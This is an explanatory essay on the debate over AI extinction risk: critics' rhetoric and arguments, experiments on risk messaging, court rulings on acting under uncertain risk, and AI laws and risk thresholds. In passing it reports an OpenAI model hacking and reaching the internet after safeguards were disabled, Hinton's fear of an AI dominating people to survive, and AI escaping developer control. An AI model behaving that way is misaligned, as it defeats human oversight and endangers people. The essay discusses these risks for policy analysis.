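Critics of warnings about AI also have ways to avoid answering them. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI. Some posts called effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety, a "doomer cult", and others linked AI safety to the "woke left". All nine lines of attack spiked after Coxon resigned.

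One of Johnston's nine, however, is the argument that existing liability laws can do the job of new regulation, which is a claim about policy and deserves a reply. He also looked for accounts that were promoting the backlash, so his count doesn't show how common these labels are among critics in general. Much of his own case is about motive. He traces many of the posts to people with ties to the AI industry or the White House, though he also found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties. Those ties are a good reason to check the claims in the posts, but they don't show that the claims are false.

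"Doomer" can describe someone who puts extinction at 90% and wants a worldwide ban, or someone who puts it at 2% and wants companies to publish their safety tests. "Panic" is similarly uninformative unless the critic shows that the alarm goes beyond the evidence. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* which said that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". That phrase assumes that extinction isn't an actual risk, which is the point in dispute. "Pascal's mugging" is a fair description of an argument that relies on a tiny chance of making a difference. A critic who uses it against someone claiming a 10% risk should say which probability he thinks is tiny, since he may mean the chance that the policy works.

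Claims about who is worried can also be useful, or they can be a way to avoid the argument. Karpf writes that practically the entire AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking. If so, the legislator shouldn't count its members' warnings as independent of one another, but their membership doesn't make the warnings wrong. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* went further and attributed the fear of extinction to men's anxiety about losing status to smarter machines.

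Alexander accused Pinker of promoting that sort of claim, including that people who fear AI can't be trusted because they live "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker (2026) disputed this in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He stood by calling most doom scenarios "preposterous" but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He also gave reasons for calling them that, including that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

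Alexander's answer, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), calls Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", but it also addresses his arguments in order. It quotes his doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 about how far language models would improve. These doubts are fair to raise, because someone who has repeatedly underestimated progress should be less confident about where it will stop, though they don't show what a more capable system would do.

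### Evidence and motive in four critics

Four critics who wrote in the weeks after Coxon's resignation made arguments about the evidence or the remedy as well as claims about motive. Ball's best arguments are about evidence. He complains that no one seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at his number. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the hacking by OpenAI's model, and Ball says he could have made up that story without inside knowledge. Ball also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who notes that OpenAI's engineers had turned off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Mitchell's point weakens the picture of an unstoppable machine, but if a company leaves a dangerous system unattended, the legislator also has a reason to send in inspectors. Ball himself wants urgent laws against harms such as fraud and deepfakes.

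Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what exactly the danger is. He breaks risk into three factors:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the probability of a harmful event, exposure is the value of what the event could destroy, and vulnerability is how susceptible that thing is to the event. If AI helped someone design a deadly virus, the direct hazard would be the virus. Somebody might design the same virus a little later without AI, so Benthall wants stronger public health institutions and liability for anyone who creates such a virus, with or without AI. Since he is also "all for AI regulation", it would be absurd to accuse him of gambling with lives.

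His argument is less convincing if the delay would give researchers time to develop vaccines. It also fits poorly with Hinton's fear of an AI that dominates people to ensure its own survival, because then the AI itself is the hazard. Benthall replies that AI researchers aren't the right people to judge whether such an AI could succeed, and that governments should fund social scientists who study how societies resist domination.

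Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, disputes the remedy, arguing that existing laws, with modifications, are adequate and that regulators should deal with AI's uses in particular sectors, such as medicine or communications, because there is no "one" AI. The word "panic" in the headline adds nothing to this argument. Lind presents Lina Khan as an ally, but the post he quotes supports new efforts "alongside enforcing existing laws". His approach also relies partly on the courts punishing companies for dangerous products, which they could not do after an extinction.

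The claims about motive are more speculative. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere, 2026) lists ways AI companies could profit from saying their product might kill everyone. Governments might pass rules only rich companies can afford to follow, the public might forget about privacy and stolen work, and customers might decide such a powerful product could replace their staff. Ball believes Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but his Prospect essay says the public has been "groomed" for years to react as it did, and accuses the tech giants of cultivating a myth of their own genius. Benthall remarks that the warnings came just as AI companies were about to sell shares, and admits he may benefit from the fear himself.

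LaBossiere recognizes that AI might kill everyone even if the executives are lying. If they are sincere and right, he thinks somebody should stop them, as neighbors would stop a man whose home project had a decent chance of blowing up the neighborhood. If they are sincere but mistaken, he would still stop them as long as nobody knew they were mistaken. So although he suspects a rhetorical trick, he ends up with a stricter policy than the licence. But his argument in the last case depends on nobody knowing that the danger is unreal, so it has the same weakness as "you cannot rule it out".

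Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the claims about hype, distraction and regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation that serves its own interests. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. He also notes that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before working in technology, and that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

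This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear to sell products. It is weaker evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because an executive can sincerely fear extinction and still prefer a rule that hurts his rivals. A critic who suspects capture should name the clause that would cause it, so that the legislator can amend it. In the licence bill, that clause might be a testing fee that small developers couldn't afford.

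### What risk messages do to audiences

Ball and LaBossiere worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

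Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. In the second, participants who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment found no significant change. Participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

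Hoes announced the result on social media with her own label, "sci-fi doom". The post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, which defends concern about existential risk, called the label "beyond obnoxious" but accepted the result.

The experiments can't show what happens in a legislature, because a participant can rate two dangers highly, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose its subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and says that the effects on funding and regulators' attention remain open questions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at policy and public debate and found the distraction claim largely unsupported. Attention to present harms hadn't fallen, and in some cases it had grown alongside talk of extinction. It might have grown faster without that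 talk, but the critics would need evidence for that.

Extinction is also a poor campaign message, at least by itself. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026. The story that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with present problems such as jobs and data centers, moved to the Hugging Face incident, and only then turned to catastrophe. Both tests took place before Coxon's resignation, which may have changed what audiences will listen to.

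A longer event can have a bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. The study had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical of the public. Those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which the paper takes as a sign that they were updating their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could produce the same pattern.

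No published experiment seems to have measured whether such messages discredit opponents. Hoes and Gilardi recorded 19 outcomes, including feelings toward AI and support for regulation, but none concerned people who disagree. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) says that the perceived conflict between people focused on present harms and people focused on future ones affects how much they trust each other and how well they work together, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any message.

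In a simple experiment, researchers could show all participants the same argument against the licence, followed by either a reply about the evidence or a reply accusing the critic of gambling with lives. They could then ask participants how much they trust the critic and whether they can still state his argument. A second version could test what happens when a critic calls a supporter of the licence a doomer.

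### An exchange, rewritten

The campaigner and the critic argue about the licence without either saying what it would do. She tells the legislator that experts put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and that the licence can't wait. The critic says the number is made up and calls her a doomer who is doing the big companies' work for them. She replies that he can't prove the risk is zero, that even 1% would be enough, and that he is gambling with his own children's lives.

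The legislator asks them to start again, this time giving their own estimates and explaining what they want.

| | Campaigner | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 | 5% | 0.5%, though it could be ten times lower |
| Preferred policy | The licence, which she expects to remove a tenth of the risk | Incident reporting and outside audits, because he expects examiners to miss dangerous models |
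| What would change their mind | A trial in which examiners missed most of the models that researchers had secretly made dangerous | A trial in which examiners caught most of those models |

The campaigner's and the critic's estimates differ by a factor of ten, but that isn't why they disagree about the licence. If the licence removed a tenth of the risk, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 200 on the campaigner's estimate of 5% and by 1 in 2,000 on the critic's 0.5%. Even at the critic's lowest figure, the reduction would be 1 in 20,000, more than twice what the $100 billion licence needs to break even. But if the examiners can't recognize a dangerous model, the licence may achieve nothing, even if the risk is 5%. The legislator can order the trial without first settling the argument about p(doom).

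## What courts and AI laws require before a government acts

Suppose examiners do well in the legislator's trial and Congress passes a law requiring the licence. An agency would then have to write the detailed rules, and developers would probably challenge them in court. American judges have already considered whether an agency may act just because nobody can rule out a harm. The leading case, from 1980, concerned benzene, a chemical used to make fuels, solvents and detergents.

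### The benzene case

In 1978, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on workers' exposure to benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had shown that benzene causes leukemia at high concentrations, but nobody had good data on low ones. OSHA made the cut because harm at low concentrations could not be ruled out. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. When OSHA proposed the cut, it asked for comments on whether industry could meet the new limit, but not on whether the old one was dangerous.

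The US Supreme Court struck down the new limit. The law told OSHA to make workplaces safe, and Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Before setting a permanent standard, OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that the standard would reduce it. The "mere possibility" that an employee somewhere might face some risk of cancer could not justify making industry spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Thousands of workplace substances were suspected of causing cancer, so OSHA's reasoning would have let it impose enormous costs for little or no benefit.

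Stevens gave two examples of what he meant by significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count, but a reasonable person might well call a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapors significant. He left the agency to draw the line between them. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA needed to find a significant risk, but he would also have required it to show that the costs bore a reasonable relationship to the benefits.

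Stevens put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". This meant showing that the risk of death was probably large enough to matter, not that a worker would probably die.

If Congress gave an AI agency the same burden, the estimated risk might be large enough. Even the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, 0.38%, is almost four times one in a thousand. But the agency would also need substantial evidence that the true risk was probably that high, and the developers' lawyers could cite Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms of the forecasts.

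The ruling still gives agencies considerable discretion. OSHA did not have to wait for deaths or come close to scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also set a looser limit, require medical tests for workers exposed to levels below it, and tighten the limit if the tests showed harm. An AI agency could similarly begin with mild rules and tighten them if incident reports showed harm.

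OSHA might have won with the industry's own numbers. An industry witness calculated that existing exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000, which is half the risk in Stevens's gasoline example. OSHA rejected the calculation, but it could have argued that a risk of that size was significant. In 1987 it reissued the limit of 1 part per million, this time with the finding the Court had required.

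### Treating a small risk as zero

Agencies sometimes want to ignore a remote risk of catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the boards that license power plants to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. It admitted that water might reach the waste if an earthquake fault opened, a meteor struck or somebody dug into the site, and it called the evidence that a suitable site existed "tentative but favorable". In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), an environmental group argued before the US Supreme Court that the boards had to consider this uncertainty each time they licensed a plant.

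The Court sided with the Commission, 8–0, for three reasons. The assumption had a limited purpose and did not decide where or how to bury the waste. The Commission had offset any optimism in that assumption by assuming elsewhere in its figures that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site closed. And the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should generally be most deferential.

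Phillips-Robins cites *Baltimore Gas* as allowing agencies to round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances. The Commission was in a strong position in that case because it had held long proceedings and published how storage could fail, and nobody seriously disputed that a leak was unlikely. An AI agency that treated the risk of extinction as zero would be in a weaker position, since many experts would dispute that figure. But if the agency examined their arguments and explained its answer, a court might well defer to it, just as a court might defer to an agency that took the risk seriously.

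The Commission had also settled the question for all plants at once, because all of them would send waste to a common site. An AI agency could do the same when five companies release systems with the same design. It could assess the shared danger in a general rule, so that no company could escape the rule by showing that its own release added nothing to the danger.

### What a legislature may do

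The benzene and nuclear waste rulings bind agencies, not Congress. The benzene ruling interpreted one statute, and Stevens noted that for some toxic substances Congress had placed the burden of proof on whoever claimed they were safe. Congress could do the same for AI models. It can also tell an agency to act early. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, and the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* upheld limits on leaded gasoline under that wording. The judges held that the agency could act on a significant risk to prevent the harm.

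The legislator needs much less evidence than an agency. When someone challenges an ordinary economic regulation passed by Congress, courts ask only whether it has a conceivable rational basis. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that basis could be "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The argument that catastrophe cannot be ruled out might therefore be enough to make the licence constitutional, though it would still be a poor reason to vote for the licence. Courts are stricter with laws that restrict speech, and a developer might argue that publishing a model is a form of speech.

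Congress would also have to give the agency a meaningful standard to apply. Stevens warned that if the workplace law had let OSHA act without finding a significant risk, Congress might have handed over more power than the Constitution permits. A licence law that required examiners to block any model that could conceivably be dangerous would be open to the same objection. A statute's wording has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

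### The White House's accounting rules

Before a major federal rule takes effect, the White House budget office reviews the agency's estimate of the rule's costs and benefits. Agencies follow Circular A-4 when preparing that estimate. The version now in force dates from 2003 and contains no specific guidance on catastrophic risk, which is why Phillips-Robins proposed adding some. As of 2022, he knew of no public cost-benefit assessment by a regulator that put a value on preventing pandemics, bioterrorism or harm from a hostile AI.

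Under the general guidance in the 2003 circular, an agency should formally analyse the uncertainties of any rule with economic effects of $1 billion or more a year, giving probabilities wherever possible. The licence would probably reach that threshold, so an AI agency would have to produce the sort of probabilities that forecasters struggle to defend. But when an agency can't put a value on an important benefit, the circular recommends working out how small the benefit could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile, which is the same method as the break-even calculation for the $100 billion licence.

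The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023 and lowered the standard annual discount rate on future benefits to 2%. Agencies had previously used both 3% and 7%. The lower rate greatly raises the present value of preventing distant disasters. Discounted over ten years, Shulman and Thornley's $1.27 trillion of benefits are worth $646 billion today at 7% and about $1.04 trillion at 2%.

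Few rules used the new version. It took effect for proposed rules in March 2024 and for the remaining final rules in January 2025. The budget office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, dates the rescission to January, probably because President Trump ordered it on the last day of that month.

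The circular covers only rules that agencies write, so Congress can pass the licence requirement without that analysis. Phillips-Robins wanted the White House to go further and issue an executive order requiring agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their fields, including experts' estimates of how likely each is.

### Hypothetical risk in Europe and at the WTO

European courts start from the precautionary principle, but they require more than a bare possibility of harm. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, leaving doctors with fewer drugs that worked. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. It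 complained that the Council was pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons.

The court upheld the ban on antibiotic additives in 2002 but rejected zero risk as a goal. It said a preventive measure can't rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (quoted in Segnana, *The Precautionary Principle*, 2002). It also said that risk "entails some probability" that the harm will occur (press release reproduced in Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002). The Council needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the available time and data allowed, but it did not have to prove that the danger was real or how serious it was. Once it had that assessment, it could decide for itself how much risk was too much.

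The EU's scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where doctors did not yet use that class of antibiotic on people. The Council went ahead anyway, relying partly on a Danish experiment with live rats. The judges allowed this because elected politicians, unlike scientists, are accountable for such decisions. As Segnana reports, they wrote that "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". But an institution that overrules its experts has to give reasons that meet at least the same scientific standard as their advice. Under this ruling, neither the campaigner's hundred signatures nor a hundred opposing ones could settle the matter.

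Unlike US judges, EU judges also apply the precautionary principle to legislation. *Fact or Fiction* discusses a later case, *Blaise*, in which the EU's highest court examined whether the law on approving pesticides complied with the principle and found nothing that made the law invalid.

In 1998, the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled on a European Communities ban on meat from cattle given growth hormones, which the US and Canada had challenged. The WTO agreement on food safety requires governments to base such a ban on a risk assessment. Science can never prove that a substance will do no harm, so a government that could act on that uncertainty alone could ban anything. The appeals body held that this uncertainty, which it said "theoretically always remains", isn't the kind of risk a government should assess.

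The appeals body also found no basis in the treaty for requiring a minimum size of risk. The lower panel had dismissed one expert's estimate of between zero and one in a million as too small to count as a scientifically identified risk. Under the appeals ruling, a risk could be tiny as long as there was evidence for it, and the evidence could come from a minority of qualified scientists, especially when lives were at stake. The treaty did require a "rational relationship" between the ban and the risk assessment.

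The Europeans lost on that last requirement. They had studies suggesting that the hormones could cause cancer, but these didn't examine the residues found in meat from treated cattle. A supporter of the licence could make a similar mistake by citing research on how a superintelligence might behave to justify restricting a model that is nothing like one. The ruling doesn't apply to AI, because that agreement covers only food, animal and plant health. Within those fields, the agreement applies to laws passed by legislatures as well as agency rules. The WTO can't strike down a law and can only authorize the winning countries to retaliate, usually with tariffs.

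US, EU and WTO judges have all refused to accept the mere possibility of harm as sufficient reason for a government to act, but they differ on how large the risk must be. In the US, OSHA must find a significant risk, while EU institutions choose their own threshold and the WTO sets no minimum.

### What AI laws ask for

The main AI laws make almost no use of probability. They assign duties based on the size of a model, or of the company behind it, and then describe the harms those companies must look for. The table shows three examples, including SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

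| | Model size | Harm that counts | Words about likelihood | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | "Unreasonable risk" | Be able to shut the model down, and don't release it if the risk is unreasonable |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
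| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption | Significant harm to the EU market, health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects | Evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, counts a harm as catastrophic only if it results from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material," which excludes a bare possibility, but the state doesn't have to prove such a risk before the law's duties apply. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a large enough model must publish a framework even if it thinks catastrophe is impossible. The framework must explain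 how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, so the company chooses the capability threshold. The law doesn't let the state block a model's release.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers,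 starting in 2028. The duties in New York and Illinois also apply without anyone having to establish the probability of harm.

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities. A general-purpose model comes under the stricter rules if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A developer can try to rebut the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk, but the developer bears the burden of proof.

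A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. It lists four risks that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the code agree to estimate the probability and severity of these harms, in numbers or in words, and to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. If a model's risks are unacceptable, they may not release it or continue developing it as planned. This is the closest thing in force to the licence, except that the company sets the standard and makes the first judgment.

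If Congress copied California's definition of catastrophic risk into a law that let an agency block releases, much more would depend on the words "foreseeable and material" than in a disclosure law, and developers would go to court over what those words mean.

### California's veto and its expert report

In his veto message, Newsom accepted catastrophic risk as a ground for law, agreeing with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He objected to how the bill chose its targets. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted a law based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were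 developing.

He then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise the state. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), puts more weight on the consequences of doing nothing. It is uncertain whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but says that if they are, those consequences would be extremely serious. It also argues that policymakers can take a harm seriously before seeing it, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

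The nuclear comparison shows that evidence can come from theory and experiment, but physicists understand bombs much better than anyone understands how an advanced AI might escape control. The phrase "if they are right" also does not address how likely that is. This omission would seriously weaken an argument for a ban, but it matters less here because the report recommended inexpensive measures such as public disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Each would also produce evidence about whether the warnings are correct.

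Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law follows much of the report's advice but keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, even though he had criticized SB 1047 for relying on size. The two differ in what they require once a model crosses the threshold, and a poorly chosen threshold does less damage if it only obliges a company to publish documents.

### Putting a number on acceptable risk

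Nuclear and aviation regulators use probabilities to limit how much estimated risk is acceptable, which the AI laws avoid doing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of these risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. In the UK, a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million a year.

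Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, or 100 times the level that the UK limits treat as unacceptable. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the tournament experts' median of 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is also unacceptable. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year. That falls between the two UK limits, where a British nuclear plant would have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. A regulator who applied the nuclear rule would therefore have to decide which group to believe, without guidance from the rule.

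For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want thresholds to inform decisions about AI without determining them. They propose that a company or regulator first state how much risk is too much. Analysts would then trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm and work out which capability would push the risk over the limit. Examiners would test for that capability directly, and finding it would trigger extra safeguards. US nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds in a similar way, to determine which safety measures are adequate.

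Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that a model enables a biological attack, and analysts think that 20 groups a year might try. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 1 in 200,000. No test can measure a change that small, but examiners can check whether the model gives novices help that otherwise only an expert could provide. The regulator could treat such help as a sign that the model probably exceeds the limit. This threshold is only as reliable as the guess of 20 groups, and other considerations should be able to override it.

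Risk thresholds are useful even when risk estimates are poor, because a company that commits to a threshold beforehand will find it harder to decide, once its product is finished, that the risk is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues warn that a threshold gives the company a reason to produce an artificially low estimate. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set thresholds, because doing so means weighing harms against benefits for all of society.

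Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest guarding against low estimates by having developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with guarantees that certain failures cannot happen. Engineers can give such guarantees for a machine they designed part by part, but AI developers can't yet do so because they only partly understand the inner workings of the systems that training produces. Regulators would therefore have to rely more on numerical limits for AI than for nuclear plants, even though the estimates for AI are weaker.

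No AI regulator appears to have adopted a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The EU code lets companies decide what level of risk is acceptable, California asks only that they publish their own capability thresholds, and Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave the choice to policymakers. Announcing a limit would be awkward, because a regulator that applied Britain's "broadly acceptable" risk of one in a million a year to human extinction would be accepting 8,000 expected deaths annually.
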